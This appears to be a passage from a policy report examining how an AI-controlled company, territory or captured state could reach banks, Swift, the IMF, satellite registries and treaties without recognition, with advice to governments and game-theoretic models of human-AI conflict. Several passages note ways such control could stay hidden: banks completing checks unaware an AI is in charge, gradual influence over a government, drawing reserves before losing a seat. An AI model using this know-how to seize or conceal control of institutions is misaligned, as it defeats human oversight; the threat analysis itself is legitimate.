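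Venezuela shows the same separation between diplomacy and banking. After Washington recognized Rodríguez, financial services involving certain Venezuelan banks still required a separate license, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control announced on 14 April in *Venezuela-related Designation Removal; Issuance of Venezuela-related General Licenses and Frequently Asked Question* (2026). *Venezuela Oil Fund Transfers Raise Bank AML Concerns, NYT Says* (Kurunç, 2026) cites a 1 December *New York Times* report that US banks including Citibank and Erebor had raised money-laundering concerns about transfers from a Venezuelan oil fund. The US Treasury itself controls that fund, and it denied having told banks to ignore the rules.

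### Swift

Swift carries instructions between banks but does not hold or move money. Its *User and shareholder eligibility criteria* give several ways to join, none of which explicitly requires diplomatic recognition. A financial institution can join if a national, regional or local government's financial regulator licenses and supervises it, and central banks can join as governmental bodies. Other financial firms can join if a supervised institution owns most of their shares or three unrelated supervised institutions recommend them.

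Sanctions are the main legal limit on access to Swift. Swift is a Belgian company and must follow EU law, so it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and several large Russian banks in 2022, even though European governments recognized both states throughout. A bank in an unrecognized territory could also join Swift and gain very little, because a message is useless unless a correspondent bank agrees to act on it.

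### Country codes and Kosovo's workaround

An unrecognized territory may also have trouble with the codes that payment systems use to identify banks and accounts. Swift identifies a bank by a code with four characters for the institution, two for the country and two for the location, sometimes followed by three for a branch. Many countries also use the International Bank Account Number (IBAN), which starts with the country's two letters. Both take those letters from ISO 3166-1, an international standard for country codes.

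The standard's maintenance agency lets the United Nations decide what counts as a country. According to the encyclopedia article *ISO 3166-1*, a new country name has to appear in one of two UN lists. One list covers UN members, members of the UN's specialized agencies and parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The other includes territories, so an entity doesn't have to be a state to qualify. Gibraltar has a code, and Taiwan has "TW" because the UN treats it as a province of China.

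Kosovo joined the IMF and the World Bank, both specialized agencies, in 2009. That would seem to meet the test, but it still has no official country code. It uses "XK" instead, from a range of codes that the standard leaves for users to assign. The European Commission, Swift and the IMF all use it too, according to ibanchecker.cash's *Kosovo IBAN Format (XK)* (2026).

The Central Bank of Kosovo (2024) requires every IBAN in the country to begin with XK, followed by two check digits and 16 more digits that identify the bank, branch and customer. The central bank's own Swift code, CBRKXKPR, also contains XK, followed by PR for Pristina. A computer checks an IBAN by moving its first four characters to the end, replacing letters with numbers (X becomes 33 and K becomes 20) and confirming that division by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. The sample number XK05 1212 0123 4567 8906 passes, but a number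 with any other pair of letters would also pass if its check digits were calculated correctly. Kosovo also needed foreign banks' software to accept the prefix, and Swift's *IBAN Registry* lists Kosovo among the countries that use IBANs.

An AI-run territory could generate IBANs with valid check digits, but it would still have to persuade Swift and foreign banks to accept its country code. Otherwise, it would have to use a recognized state's code, which would probably require that state's cooperation.

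### How unrecognized authorities make payments

Taiwan has had the least difficulty. Its central bank held about $600 billion in foreign reserves at the end of 2025, among the largest in the world, although only about a dozen states recognize its government. Section 25B probably covers the central bank's accounts in the United States because of the Taiwan Relations Act. Taiwan's commercial banks have branches in New York, where regulators treat them like other foreign banks. In 2016 New York State fined one of them, Mega Bank, $180 million for weak controls against money laundering. The size of Taiwan's economy helps a great deal, since foreign banks lose business by staying away.

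Kosovo adopted the German mark in 1999 and the euro in 2002 without joining the euro area, so it cannot issue euros or vote on interest rates. The European Central Bank gave Kosovo's central bank access to up to €100 million in emergency funding in 2020, even though five EU members do not recognize Kosovo. Foreign-owned banks hold most of the country's banking assets, which links local customers to banking groups abroad. As of June 2026, Kosovo was still outside the Single Euro Payments Area, within which euro transfers are cheap and quick. Its international transfers go over Swift instead, according to ibanchecker.cash.

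Northern Cyprus depends on Turkey, the only state that recognizes it. It uses the Turkish lira, and Turkish banks provide its main financial connection to the rest of the world. This has worked for decades, but the territory has no say in Turkish monetary policy. By official figures, consumer prices in Northern Cyprus rose by almost 95 percent in 2022. Turkey could also cut the banking connection, so a territory with one patron still depends on a foreign government's decisions, though on one government rather than many.

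No UN member recognized Somaliland until Israel did in December 2025. Somaliland has its own central bank and currency, but many people pay each other in dollars by mobile phone. Telesom, a local telephone company, launched the Zaad mobile-money service in 2009. By 2012 active Zaad customers averaged more than 30 transactions a month, compared with 8.5 globally, according to a 2013 case study by the mobile operators' association GSMA. Such a system needs no foreign approval as long as the money stays inside the territory.

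Money from abroad is harder for Somaliland to secure. Many families rely on remittance companies such as Dahabshiil, which need bank accounts in the countries where relatives live and work. Barclays moved to close Dahabshiil's account in Britain in 2013, as part of a wider withdrawal from money-transfer firms that it considered risky. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, and the two companies settled in 2014. Barclays was worried about money laundering, and recognizing Somaliland would not have removed that worry.

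The Taliban have relied on banknotes flown in by the United Nations, which began shipping dollars to pay for aid after foreign banks largely stopped sending money to Afghanistan in 2021. The US government's inspector general for Afghanistan reported in January 2024 that these shipments had reached at least $2.9 billion. The UN puts the cash into a private bank, but some of the dollars reach the Taliban-run central bank when aid agencies exchange them for local currency. The US Treasury licensed most ordinary transactions with Afghan institutions in February 2022, so American law was no longer the main barrier. Foreign banks still stayed away, and the country's largest account in New York remained frozen.

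Cash shipments would serve an AI-controlled entity poorly. The cash has to come in by plane, and a government could hardly use banknotes to pay for a foreign data center's services. The UN also sends the money to help Afghans who need aid, and it can stop. But the shipments show how reluctant donors are to let a payment blockade starve a population, and people living under an AI's administration would have the same claim to donors' help.

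### Cards and stablecoins

Card networks decide which territories to serve without consulting foreign ministries. Visa and Mastercard stopped supporting cards in Crimea in December 2014, after the United States banned most business there, and suspended operations in Russia in March 2022. Banks issue the cards and check the customers, so an AI-run company with a bank account could normally get a card from its bank.

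Stablecoin holders can transfer tokens directly on a shared digital ledger, without a correspondent bank. Stablecoins are still within governments' reach, because the issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can freeze the tokens at a given address so that the holder cannot move them. In March 2025 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $28 million belonging to Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange under US and EU sanctions.

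The GENIUS Act became US law in July 2025 and takes full effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. It lets a company issue payment stablecoins in the United States only if the company has the technology to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or block their transfer, and does obey them. Each order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to challenge before a court or agency. The Act also bars exchanges and similar firms from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoins in the United States unless that issuer can obey such orders.

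This procedure does not depend on recognition. But an order would work only against addresses that investigators had linked to the entity, and a mistake could freeze the money of people who had merely traded with it.

Stablecoins can also serve a recognized authority that controls no banks. In 2020, Guaidó wanted to pay health workers in Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro's government controlled the banking system. The stablecoin issuer Circle announced that November that it was helping to deliver the money in its tokens, with the US government's approval. Guaidó had recognition and a Treasury license. An AI-controlled territory would more likely control its local banks but lack a license if the United States imposed sanctions.

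### Payments by AI agents

Companies have built systems that let AI agents spend money. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It registers and verifies agents, then gives them digital tokens to use in place of the customer's card number. In October 2025, Visa published a protocol that lets merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from ordinary bots.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organizations, records a user's consent to an agent's purchases. The user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. If the user is present, they approve the specific basket of goods. If not, they sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy goods that meet them. The merchant and the bank can consult the mandate if the user later disputes a purchase.

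Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released a system called x402 in May 2025 for smaller and more frequent purchases. When an AI agent requests data or computing time from a website, the website replies with a price, and the agent attaches a stablecoin payment to its next request. The agent does not need an account with each seller. The stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the tokens, and exchanges check customers who want to convert the tokens into bank money.

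The card systems and Google's mandates are designed for agents that a person or company has authorized to act. An AI-run company can fit this design because the company can be the customer. But when a US bank opens an account for a company, it generally has to identify each person who owns at least 25 percent of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Regulators wrote that rule for companies that hid their human owners, not for companies whose named manager carries out an AI's decisions. A bank could therefore complete every required check without learning that an AI was in charge.

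## Membership of the IMF and other international bodies

States hold some of their reserves at the IMF, where the member countries decide together who may use them. Members can also ask for loans, vote on the Fund's decisions and apply to join the World Bank. A breakaway territory (kind B) would have to be admitted as a new member. An existing state under an AI's control (kind C) is probably already a member, so the question is who acts for it. Companies (kind A) cannot join.

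### What a quota brings

When a country joins the IMF, the Fund assigns it a quota in the same range as those of members with comparable economies (Beijing Review, 2010). The Fund measures quotas in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that it allots to members and that they can exchange for currency. One SDR was worth about $1.36 in late July 2026. The quota determines how much the member pays in and its share of any new SDRs, and it affects how many votes the member has and how much it can borrow.

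A new member normally pays a quarter of its quota in SDRs or a major foreign currency and the rest in its own currency. It can withdraw that quarter, called its "reserve tranche", without accepting the policy conditions that come with a loan.

Suppose an AI-administered territory had joined before 2021 with a quota of SDR 10 million, about the size of a small island state's. It would have paid in SDR 2.5 million of hard currency. On 23 August 2021 the IMF allotted about $650 billion in new SDRs, and each member received 95.8455 percent of its quota, according to the IMF's *2021 General SDR Allocation* (2021). The territory's share would have been:

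- 10 million × 0.958455 = SDR 9.58 million
- 9.58 million ÷ 0.700343 SDR per dollar = about $13.7 million

The exchange rate is the one the IMF's *SDR Tracker* uses for the allocation. At the same rate, Tuvalu received about $3.4 million and Kosovo about $113 million.

SDRs cost nothing to hold, but a member that spends them pays interest on the difference between its allocation and what it still holds. At the July 2026 rate of 2.927 percent, the territory would owe about $380,000 a year if it spent them all. That is a cheap loan with no fixed repayment date, but the IMF has made only four general allocations since it created SDRs in 1969.

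Ordinary IMF loans would not be large either. In 2010 Kosovo obtained a loan facility of SDR 92.7 million, or 157 percent of its quota (IMF 2010). At the same multiple, the territory could borrow about $21 million. That could help a small government through a bad year, but it would cover little of a large AI data center, which costs billions.

The territory might get a large quota even with only a few thousand residents, because the IMF's quota formula uses national output, openness to trade, the variability of payments from abroad, and reserves, but not population. Large exports of computing services could therefore raise its calculated quota, though the members need not follow the formula.

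Membership also brings surveillance, the IMF's regular review of each member's economy. The member has to supply statistics and meet visiting IMF staff. Czechoslovakia had to leave at the end of 1954 because it would not provide the information the Fund required. The staff could not tell from the statistics whether an AI made a government's decisions, but they might become suspicious if officials could not explain their own policies.

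Countries can manage without the IMF. Switzerland stayed out until 1992, and Taiwan, which is outside today, has large reserves of its own.

### How Kosovo joined

Kosovo applied to join the IMF on 10 July 2008, less than five months after declaring independence from Serbia. The Fund first had to decide whether Kosovo was a state. On 15 July, the IMF (2008) announced that Kosovo had seceded as "a new independent state", while Serbia kept its own membership, quota and assets.

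Only 43 states recognized Kosovo at the time, according to The Irish Times' *IMF recognises Kosovo secession from Serbia*. They made up less than a quarter of the IMF's members, but they included all the G7 countries and probably held more than half of the votes. Two years earlier, when the Fund made the same finding about Montenegro, it said it was "reflecting the views of the international community" (*Statement on Membership of the Republics of Montenegro and Serbia*, IMF, 2006).

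Once the Fund accepts that an applicant is a state, the process has four steps:

1. The Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, investigates the application.
2. It recommends a quota and other terms to the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat.
3. The governors vote.
4. The country passes any laws it needs to carry out its obligations, then signs the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement.

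The IMF's governors approved Kosovo's membership in May 2009. GlobalMarkets' *Members only* reports that approval needed a simple majority, and that 96 members voted in favor, 10 voted against and 32 abstained. Kosovo joined on 29 June with a quota of SDR 59 million. On the same day it joined the World Bank, which requires IMF membership. It was the only IMF member outside the United Nations.

Joining the IMF did not oblige the other members to recognize Kosovo. Romania declared that it still did not regard Kosovo as a state, Slovakia reserved its position, and Serbia called the accession null and void. Verdragenbank's *Overeenkomst betreffende het Internationale Monetaire Fonds*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records all three declarations. A Serbian official told GlobalMarkets that Serbia mainly wanted to keep Kosovo out of bodies where membership implied sovereignty,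 and that the IMF was "not that kind of organization".

To join the IMF, an AI-run territory would need support from members holding a majority of the votes, even if they were a minority of the member countries. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes and could not block admission alone, but the G7 and the other EU members together have about 54 percent and could.

### Who acts for an existing member

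When two governments claim the same country, or it is unclear whether other countries accept a government, the IMF follows the view of members with a majority of the voting power.

China's IMF seat shows how long a change of representation can take. The Nationalist government, which had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, kept the seat because most members did not yet recognize the Communist government in Beijing. The UN General Assembly gave China's UN seat to Beijing in October 1971, but the IMF was not bound by that vote and continued to deal with Taiwan for more than eight years afterward. *Toward Universal Membership*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, describes those years.

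Beijing caused part of the delay by demanding that the Fund expel Taiwan's representatives before any talks. The Fund's managers replied that if they did so before Beijing accepted the duties of membership, China would cease to be a member. Beijing took over the seat in April 1980, after the United States had switched recognition to it.

A few days before the UN vote in 1971, Taiwan's government prepared for the loss of its seat by withdrawing the reserve assets it was entitled to draw from the IMF. In 1980 the Executive Board narrowly approved an American proposal under which Taiwan repaid that drawing and received gold that the IMF was returning to its members. Beijing had negotiated the opposite arrangement with IMF staff and protested in vain. An AI-controlled government that expected to lose its seat could likewise draw its reserve tranche and exchange its SDRs beforehand.

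Taiwan also considered leaving the Fund in early 1972 and reapplying to represent only the territory it controlled. It dropped the idea, partly because the governors seemed extremely unlikely to readmit it. A government that loses a dispute over who represents a country cannot count on rejoining as a new member.

### Venezuela and Afghanistan

The IMF paused its dealings with Venezuela in March 2019. SABC News reported that more than 50 members, together holding a majority of the votes, had refused to recognize Nicolás Maduro's government. The Fund did not give Juan Guaidó access instead.

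Venezuela remained an IMF member throughout the dispute over its leadership and received about SDR 3.57 billion in the 2021 allocation, but could not use it. After Maduro's capture in January 2026, access to the reserves still depended on whether IMF members recognized the new leadership, according to IntelliNews' *IMF says leadership recognition needed before Venezuela can tap $4.9bn reserves*.

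On 16 April the IMF (2026) announced that it was dealing with Delcy Rodríguez's government. In a Q&A days later, the IMF (2026) said that members with more than 50 percent of the votes "recognize or deal with" that government in their own relations with Venezuela. The decision gave Venezuela access to about $4.9 billion (SDR 3.6 billion), most of which had reached its account during the pause in dealings.

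The words "or deal with" could allow an AI-controlled government to pass the IMF's test without anyone formally recognizing it. Many countries avoid formal statements about governments, as Britain has since 1980. The AI-controlled government could pass if enough of them kept their embassies open and kept doing business with it. Governments that wanted to exclude it would have to avoid treating it as the government in their everyday relations.

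Access to its reserves did not bring Venezuela an IMF loan, which would require a formal request, policy commitments and adequate data. Venezuela first used its own money, drawing $346 million from its reserve tranche in July 2026 after the June earthquakes. IntelliNews' *IMF confirms Georgieva-Rodríguez talks on Venezuela reserves* (2026) reports that the tranche then stood at nearly $350 million, so the drawing used almost all of it. The country's SDRs, worth about $4.5 billion, are a separate asset.

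Technical help is also returning. IMF staff planned to visit Venezuela in early December to discuss statistics, tax administration and government cash management, according to *Personal del FMI visitará Venezuela en diciembre* (Padilla, 2026).

The World Bank (2026) resumed dealings on the same day as the IMF and said it was following the outcome of the Fund's poll. Martinez (2026) reports in *Development Bank Backs Return to Venezuela* that the Inter-American Development Bank did not vote to resume work until 13 November, and that its decision approved no loans. A government that wins the IMF's poll can therefore gain access to the World Bank almost automatically, but regional banks may take longer.

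The Taliban lost access much faster than Maduro did. They took Kabul on 15 August 2021, eight days before the SDR allocation. On 18 August, an IMF spokesperson said there was "a lack of clarity within the international community" about who governed Afghanistan, so the country could not use its SDRs or other IMF resources. The South China Morning Post reported that Afghanistan would still receive its allocation. Afghanistan's share was SDR 310.3 million, or about $443 million.

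Uncertainty about their recognition was enough to block the Taliban at the IMF, without a majority first rejecting them. By August 2026 they had working relations with many countries, but only Russia formally recognized them, according to AFP's *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (2026). Relations with many countries would meet the IMF's test only if those countries held most of the votes.

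An AI that took power openly might cause the same uncertainty, but one that gradually gained influence over a government in office might not.

The IMF counts its members' votes, whereas under England's one-voice principle a single statement from the Foreign Secretary binds the courts. Britain alone could not have kept Venezuela from its SDRs, because it has only about 4 percent of the IMF's votes, and the IMF's decision in April did not release the Venezuelan gold in London. *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule* (Lopez, 2026) draws the same contrast.

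### The United Nations and the World Trade Organization

Other organizations have their own entry rules, and these determine who can keep a newcomer out.

| Body | Who can join | Who can block a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Countries | Members with at least half of the votes cast |
| World Bank | IMF members | Members with at least half of the votes cast |
| United Nations | States | Any permanent member of the Security Council, or just over a third of the General Assembly |
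| World Trade Organization | States and separate customs territories | In practice, any member |
| International Telecommunication Union | States | For a state outside the UN, just over a third of members |

The United Nations is the hardest of these bodies to join. The Security Council must recommend the applicant, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto the recommendation. Two-thirds of the General Assembly must then agree. Russia's opposition has kept Kosovo out, and the United States vetoed Palestine's application in 2024. An AI-run breakaway territory would need all five permanent members to support it or abstain.

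When a state is already a UN member, the UN decides only who may represent it. The country's head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs its delegates' credentials, a committee of nine states examines them, and the General Assembly makes the final decision. Each state has one vote, unlike at the IMF, so the two bodies can reach different results. Maduro's diplomats kept Venezuela's UN seat during the years when the IMF would not deal with his government. The Taliban control Afghanistan but have not obtained its seat, because the committee has repeatedly put off a decision since 2021.

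To unseat an AI-controlled government, other countries would have to challenge its credentials openly and persuade most of the Assembly.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is unusual because a member need not be a state. A "separate customs territory" can join if it has full autonomy over its foreign trade and the other matters that the WTO's agreements cover. Hong Kong has been a member since the WTO began in 1995. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

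WTO membership gives Taiwan much of what a recognized state gets in trade. Other members must generally charge the same tariffs on its goods as on one another's, and it can bring complaints against them. In 2016 a WTO panel largely upheld its complaint about Canadian duties on steel pipe. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a country that loses can often block the result by appealing.

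An AI-run territory would find it hard to follow Taiwan's example. Taiwan applied for membership in 1990 and had to wait for China to join first, under an understanding that the members reached in 1992. WTO members normally admit newcomers by consensus, so the state that the territory had left could hold up its application indefinitely. A territory whose parent state agreed to give it full control of its trade would have a much better chance, even if nobody considered it a state.

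### Radio frequencies and satellites

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates international use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Satellites that are too close together and use the same frequency can drown out each other's signals. To prevent this, ITU members agree on which services may use which frequencies and register their satellite networks with the ITU.

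Only a national "administration", usually a communications ministry or regulator, can submit a satellite filing. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The operator asks an administration to file for its planned frequencies and orbits.
2. The ITU publishes the details, and other administrations say whether they expect interference.
3. The administrations negotiate where the rules require it.
4. The ITU records the frequencies in its master register, generally after the operator has begun using them within seven years of the filing.

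Other countries must take a properly recorded network into account when they plan their own, though the ITU cannot force them to. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board told Russia to stop interfering with several European countries' satellites, but it could not punish Russia if it refused. Even so, an operator without a filing has no protected position, and other countries can treat its signals as interference.

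An AI-controlled entity can replace most of what the IMF offers by borrowing from banks, building up its own reserves or selling services. But there is no alternative to the international register of frequencies, so an entity that relied on its own satellites to connect its computers, or put the computers themselves in orbit, would need a national administration to file for it. SpaceX has already sought permission for computing in orbit. In January 2026 it asked the US communications regulator to let it launch up to a million satellites as data centers.

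Filings matter much less to an entity that only wants to communicate. It can rent satellite capacity or use undersea cables, which carry most international data and need no frequencies. But whoever owns the satellites or lands the cables can cut the connection.

To operate satellites, an AI-run company would need a license and a filing from one willing country. SpaceX has used filings from the United States and Norway for its Starlink satellites, so companies have some choice. Small countries have also filed on a large scale. Around 1990 Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth. It kept several and leased them to satellite companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for constellations totaling more than 300,000 satellites.

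A breakaway territory could not file for an orbital position itself unless it joined the ITU, but a friendly member could file on its behalf. Taiwan is not a member either, but its largest telephone company, Chunghwa Telecom, co-owns the ST-2 communications satellite with Singapore's Singtel, and the satellite uses an orbital position that Singapore registered.

Kosovo had a similar arrangement for telephone numbers, and for years its mobile networks borrowed the international dialing codes of Monaco and Slovenia. The ITU assigned it the code 383 in 2016, after Serbia agreed to request one. Like Kosovo's improvised bank codes, the borrowed dialing codes kept services running without settling its status, but each arrangement depended on another country's cooperation.

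An existing state under an AI's control would already have an administration that could file for its own satellites or for those of an AI-run company. Other governments could object that a particular network would cause interference, but the filing rules do not require the state to disclose who decided to file.

Governments that wanted to keep an AI-controlled entity from operating satellites would do better to press the national administration that files for its satellites with the ITU. When Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink terminals were operating in the country without permission, the Radio Regulations Board took the matter up with Norway and the United States because they had filed for the network. Whether or not they recognize the entity, governments could also refuse to launch its satellites or deny them permission to communicate with ground stations on their territory.

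## Making treaties and other binding agreements

A treaty binds later governments as well as the one that signed it, and the other party can treat a breach as a violation of international law. Lack of recognition can make it hard for an AI-controlled entity to sign treaties. It matters less for other agreements, because governments have often made written agreements with authorities they refuse to recognize.

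### Who can make a treaty

Treaty capacity is the legal ability to make agreements that are binding under international law. The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Article 6 gives every state treaty capacity and does not mention recognition. A breakaway territory (kind B) that met the criteria for statehood could therefore make a treaty with any willing state. Few states would be willing, because signing a bilateral treaty usually implies recognition.

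A willing partner may also give way to pressure. In January 2024 Ethiopia signed a memorandum with Somaliland to gain access to the sea, and Somaliland said Ethiopia would recognize it in return. Somalia, which claims Somaliland, protested. That December, in talks hosted by Turkey, Ethiopia agreed to seek access to the sea under Somalia's authority instead.

States also make agreements with bodies that are not states. Under article 3 of the Vienna Convention, such agreements can have legal force if the other party is a "subject of international law", meaning that it has rights or duties under that law. International organizations qualify, and a companion convention of 1986 confirms that they can make the treaties they need to do their work. Article 3 does not list the other subjects. Companies generally cannot make treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that an oil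 concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract, and a government's deal with an AI-run company (kind A) would also be only a contract.

An existing state under an AI's control (kind C) can still make treaties. Its head of state, head of government and foreign minister can each commit it to a treaty without showing written authority, even if an AI drafted every word. The state could later disown the treaty only in narrow circumstances, for example if the signing obviously broke a fundamental rule of its own law about who may make treaties. A treaty partner deceived by the state about the AI's role might argue that the treaty was void for fraud, but no court has considered that argument.

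### Treaties open to "all States"

Many multilateral treaties let any state join. A depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records, receives the applications and notifies the other parties. The UN Secretary-General does this for more than 500 treaties.

The words "all States" create a problem for the Secretary-General when governments disagree about whether an applicant is a state. Since 1973 the Secretary-General has followed the General Assembly's practice on such questions and can ask for its opinion if in doubt. Other treaties, including the Vienna Convention, avoid the problem by admitting members of the United Nations or any of its specialized agencies. The IMF is one of those agencies, so an AI-run territory that joined it would also formally qualify for these treaties.

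Palestine's attempts to join treaties show how much depends on the depositary. In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization tried to join the Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war. Switzerland, their depositary, said it could not decide whether the application was valid because governments disagreed about whether a Palestinian state existed. UNESCO, a UN specialized agency, admitted Palestine in 2011. In November 2012 the General Assembly voted by 138 to 9, with 41 abstentions, to treat Palestine as a non-member observer state. When Palestine applied to join 15 treaties in April 2014, Switzerland and the Secretary-General accepted its applications.

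The United States could not veto any of this, but American law barred payments to UN agencies that admitted Palestine. When UNESCO did so, it lost the American contributions that had provided more than a fifth of its budget.

Palestine's membership in the International Criminal Court then took effect in April 2015. UN officials called accepting its accession papers an administrative step that did not settle whether Palestine was a state. The United States and Israel objected that Palestine was not a state. A depositary circulates such objections but does not rule on them, and a government that objects can deny that the treaty creates any obligations between it and the newcomer.

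In 2021 the court's judges held by a majority that Palestine's accession was enough to give the court jurisdiction over the Palestinian territories, without deciding whether Palestine was a state for other purposes. On that basis, the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024, even though Israel had rejected Palestine's accession.

### What else a treaty party gains

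The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations, which publishes them. A party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the ICJ. Registering a document does not help an entity prove it is a state, because the UN Secretariat says registration does not change the status of the document or its parties.

Access to the ICJ is more valuable. Only states can be parties to its cases, and both sides must consent, often through a clause in an earlier treaty. UN members have access automatically, and other states can apply for it. In 2018 Palestine used a protocol on diplomatic relations to sue the United States for moving its embassy to Jerusalem. The United States replied that it had no treaty relations with Palestine, and in 2021 Palestine asked the court to postpone the hearings.

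An AI-run territory could try the same approach but would probably get the same answer. An AI-controlled government of an existing state would already have access to the court, and other states could sue it there under any treaty clause its human predecessors had accepted.

### Agreements without recognition

On 29 February 2020 the United States signed an agreement in Doha with the Taliban, who were then fighting the Afghan government that the United States recognized. Craft attached the text to the *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020) and asked the Security Council to circulate it. The United States promised to withdraw its forces within 14 months, and the Taliban promised to prevent al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies.

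The agreement uses the Taliban's own name for their state, the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, but adds each time that Washington does not recognize this emirate as a state and that people know it as the Taliban. The full formula appears 18 times in four pages, including in the title and twice in the signature block.

Even so, the drafting has weaknesses. The formula does not address whether the Taliban were Afghanistan's government, which was the real question, since nobody doubted that Afghanistan was a state. On the same day, the United States issued a joint declaration with the government in Kabul that described Afghanistan's Islamic Republic as a recognized sovereign state, but that government fell in August 2021. The Taliban also promised not to give passports or visas to people who threatened American security, and to deal with asylum seekers under international migration law. Such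 promises make sense only for an authority that governs. The agreement partly dealt with this by limiting the Taliban's obligations to areas they controlled until a new Afghan government took office.

The United States uses a different method with Taiwan. The American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation, signs agreements with the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, so neither government appears as a party. The two offices have concluded agreements on subjects as sensitive as nuclear power, and in June 2023 they signed a trade agreement, which Congress approved by statute. The Taiwan Relations Act requires the executive to report the institute's agreements to Congress and keeps earlier treaties with Taiwan in force. An AI-run territory could easily set up its own office, but persuading Congress to support an American counterpart would be much harder.

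A government can also make an agreement with an armed group, for example on how to treat prisoners, without conceding that the group is legitimate. Under a provision common to all four Geneva Conventions, the sides in a civil war should try to adopt more of the conventions' rules through "special agreements". Applying the provision does not change either side's legal status. The warring parties in Bosnia made such an agreement in May 1992 at the invitation of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

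The legal force of agreements with armed groups is less certain. Sierra Leone's government promised rebels an amnesty in a 1999 peace agreement. In 2004 the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the agreement was not a treaty and that it could prosecute the rebels despite the amnesty. The human officials of an AI-controlled entity should be wary of relying on a similar promise.

### What to write and what to avoid

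Because recognition depends on intention, a government that negotiates with an AI-controlled entity can do a great deal to protect itself through careful drafting.

| Part of the agreement | Write | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A denial of recognition both as a state and as a government | "Government of" or "Republic of" without a denial |
| Signatories | Representative offices, companies or named envoys | Ambassadors or heads of state |
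| Legal effect | Whether the text is binding and, if so, under which law | Silence |
| Duties | Acts in "areas under its control" | Promises about passports or nationality |
| Later contact | Liaison officers or a joint committee | Embassies or "diplomatic relations" |
| The AI | Which organization answers for the AI's acts, including those of copies and later versions | A promise by a particular model |

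To decide if an agreement is binding, courts look at whether the document creates obligations, whatever its title. In 1994 the ICJ held that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. A government that wants only a political understanding should say so in the text.

The government should also tell its own courts that it has not recognized the entity. Judges may otherwise infer recognition from the government's dealings with the entity, although British judges may not.

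### Why either side would keep a bargain

The Doha agreement names no court or arbitrator to settle disputes. In 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in central Kabul. The United States accused the Taliban of grossly violating the agreement by sheltering him, and the Taliban said the strike had violated it. An agreement with an AI-controlled entity could lead to the same kind of dispute, so negotiators need to know what would give each side a reason to comply.

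*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that large promises of peace between humans and AIs are not credible but small contracts can be. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are about as capable as humans, have different goals and could do serious harm. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000.

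A contract not to attack would not help, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce an ordinary sale. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, whichever side cheated would have to pay damages. In the model, each side gains only 3 points from a completed sale, but after 1,667 sales each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

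Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with these rights, since a side that expects an attack will want to strike first. But they hope that granting the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

Their numbers are only illustrative, but the result is more fragile than they suggest. The model values later gains as much as immediate ones. They say that dropping this assumption would generally mean only that more sales were needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each sale is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points. To reach 5,000, the loss in value would have to be below 0.06 percent per sale. Frequent, valuable trade would therefore do more for peace than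 an occasional exchange.

An AI-run company can already enforce contracts in its own name, but an unrecognized territory may be unable to sue a customer who cheats it. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a government that closes its courts to the territory gives it one less reason to prefer trade to force. The government could reduce this risk by letting the territory's companies sue while still refusing to recognize the territory.

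Salib and Goldstein also consider the objection that law merely reflects power. They reply that judges, police and companies do follow legal rules, so changing those rules changes behavior. This is a good answer within one country but a weaker one for an agreement between two governments, since no outside authority can force a powerful state to pay damages.

### When the AI no longer needs its partner

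In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that trade protects humans only while they have leverage over the AI, either because it needs what they supply or because they can inflict losses on it in a conflict.

Suppose humans need 20 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is enough to keep them working with the AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output without them, it would lose 30 percent if they stopped cooperating, so it could leave them their 20 percent and still gain. If it could produce 85 percent alone, it would lose only 15 percent, and an AI that did not care about humans would not leave them enough. If humans could also threaten damage equal to 10 percent of its output, the AI would stand to lose 25 percent in total, and a bargain would again be possible. However, the AI would be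 accepting it to avoid damage and would have done better without humans.

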